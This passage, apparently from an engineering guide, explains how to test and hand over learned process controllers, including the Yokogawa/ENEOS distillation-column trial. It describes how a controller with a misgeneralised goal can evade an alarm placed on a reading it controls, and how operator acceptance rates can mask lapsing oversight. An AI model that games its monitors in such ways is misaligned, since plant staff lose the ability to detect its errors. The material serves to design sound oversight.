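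An engineer can test the copy without a simulator by altering one input at a time. The engineer takes a recorded moment when both thermometers showed the setpoint and lowers only the pipe reading by 3 degrees. The copy opens the valve by 2.4 points. Lowering only the tank reading has no effect. The engineer should also raise each reading separately, because a copy that used the higher of the two wouldn't respond to a fall in either one alone. The same kind of test exposed causal confusion in the drone.

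If the copy is simple enough, an engineer can read its rule instead. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that, in a small game, a misgeneralised goal was visible in a readable decision tree but not in neural networks that behaved the same way.

Tests with changed equipment are harder to mark as a pass or a fail. With the half-strength valve, the tank's copy keeps its gain of 0.8. How much too low that is depends on whether the operator was protecting the valve or the product. The engineer can measure the copy's response, but someone has to decide what the right response is.

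Incident reports are a good source of tests for rare faults. In the refinery's catalytic cracker, the engineer could simulate a cooling riser twice, once with the air blower working and once with it failing. The copy should add hot catalyst in the first run but not in the second. If the engineer tested only the first case, a copy that always adds catalyst would pass.

At each stage, the engineer should record the copy's moves as well as the outcome. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) found that altered inputs can substantially change a robot's movements even when the robot completes its task. Similarly, a copy trained on a tank operator could reach the setpoint while moving the valve far more than the operator did.

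In advice-only mode, the system reads the real sensors and proposes moves, and the operator decides whether to make them. If the operator rejects a proposed valve move because of a phone call from the next unit, the engineer learns that the system lacks that information. But the operator's moves still determine which situations arise, so the system also needs a trial in control to test how it handles situations created by its own moves. At first, it should have limited authority, with hard limits on its moves and a quick way to return to manual control.

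Those limits should use measurements that the copy doesn't control. If the tank's overheating alarm used the pipe thermometer, the copy would keep that reading at the setpoint, and the alarm wouldn't go off, however much hotter the tank was than the pipe. An alarm on the tank thermometer, set to go off when the tank is 5 degrees too hot, would prevent a dangerous temperature. But it would miss a steady error of 3 degrees, so hard limits may not reveal a wrong goal even though they contain the damage from it.

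### Handing over a distillation column

Yokogawa's controller at a Japanese chemical plant shows how a company can carry out such a handover. It learned by reinforcement learning instead of imitation, so its designers had to write down what they wanted. The plant, then owned by JSR and now by ENEOS Materials, separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level in the distillation column steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional controllers hadn't done this well enough.

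Yokogawa (2022) built a simulator from the plant's design information and trained the controller on it. Engineers then checked the controller's responses against past records, including periods when something had gone wrong. They also ran it on live data and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. If the engineers couldn't explain the controller's behaviour or see a clear energy saving, they went back to training it.

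For the next six months, operators reviewed each proposed valve setting and manually entered the ones they accepted. The controller then moved the valves itself from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Control Global reported that Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, told Yokogawa's user conference that it ran for 35 days (840 hours) without a manual takeover or any product outside its specification. Written rules limited its moves, and operators could switch back to conventional control. The existing alarms stayed active, as did the interlocks, which block actions unless certain safety conditions hold.

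A trial of almost a year followed, during which outside temperatures varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller used 40% less steam than manual control. The plant then formally adopted the controller, which by 2026 had been in use for more than four years.

These accounts come from the companies involved, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage. The 2023 announcement cites the same model's continued use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown as a sign of robustness, but Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* says that a new version began work in April 2022, after a shutdown. Both could be true if they refer to different shutdowns, but neither explains what changed at the plant, so they are weak evidence of how the model handles changed equipment.

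### Judging a move that nobody expected

During the 35 days, operators phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the controller, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. The designers had written down the goal, so engineers could judge a surprising move by its effect on the liquid level, product quality and steam use. Engineers who judge a controller that imitates operators only by its agreement with them will count surprising improvements as errors and familiar but harmful moves as correct.

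Writing down a correct reward doesn't guarantee that the controller will pursue it, as CoinRun showed. But knowing the intended goal let Langosco and colleagues count the coins the agent missed. An engineer testing a copy also needs a list of requirements to check it against, even if training didn't use one. For the tank, the list might include a maximum temperature error, a limit on steam use and a ban on valve positions that cause rattling.

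Such a list of requirements can expose the copy that protects the pipe. It can't show whether the operator's gradual corrections protected the product or the valve unless someone adds a requirement for each. Engineers could show the operator simulated recoveries with the smaller valve and ask which are acceptable, but they would have to trust the operator's answers.

### What a successful trial can miss

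A long trial may not include the situations that the copy handles badly. Suppose a fault that it handles disastrously has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring on any day. The chance that the fault never occurs is about 97% in a 35-day trial (0.999³⁵) and 69% in a year-long one. The trial would have to last more than eight years to have a 95% chance of including the fault. Simulating the fault takes far less time, but someone has to think of it, and the simulator has to reproduce it correctly.

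Advice-only running has a different weakness, which is that operators may accept advice without judging it. According to Yokogawa, the distillation column operators who had been nervous later felt comfortable leaving the controller to work. Their comfort may be a reasonable response to a good record, but people can also grow comfortable because they have stopped checking.

The acceptance rate can't show whether the copy is making better proposals or the operator is checking fewer of them. Suppose 5% of the copy's proposals are bad, and the operator rejects every bad proposal they examine and accepts everything else. The acceptance rate is 97.5% if the operator examines half of the proposals and 99.5% if they examine a tenth, so the copy appears to improve as the operator pays less attention.

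One remedy is for operators to enter their own move before they see the copy's. Another is to show them some deliberately bad proposals, which are blocked from reaching the valve. If an operator catches 4 out of 20, they probably notice about a fifth of the bad ones. If they reject 1% of the real proposals, that would suggest about 5% are bad. This estimate assumes that the planted errors are as easy to spot as the real ones, but a proposal to open the valve fully is much easier to spot than one that keeps the tank 3 degrees too hot.
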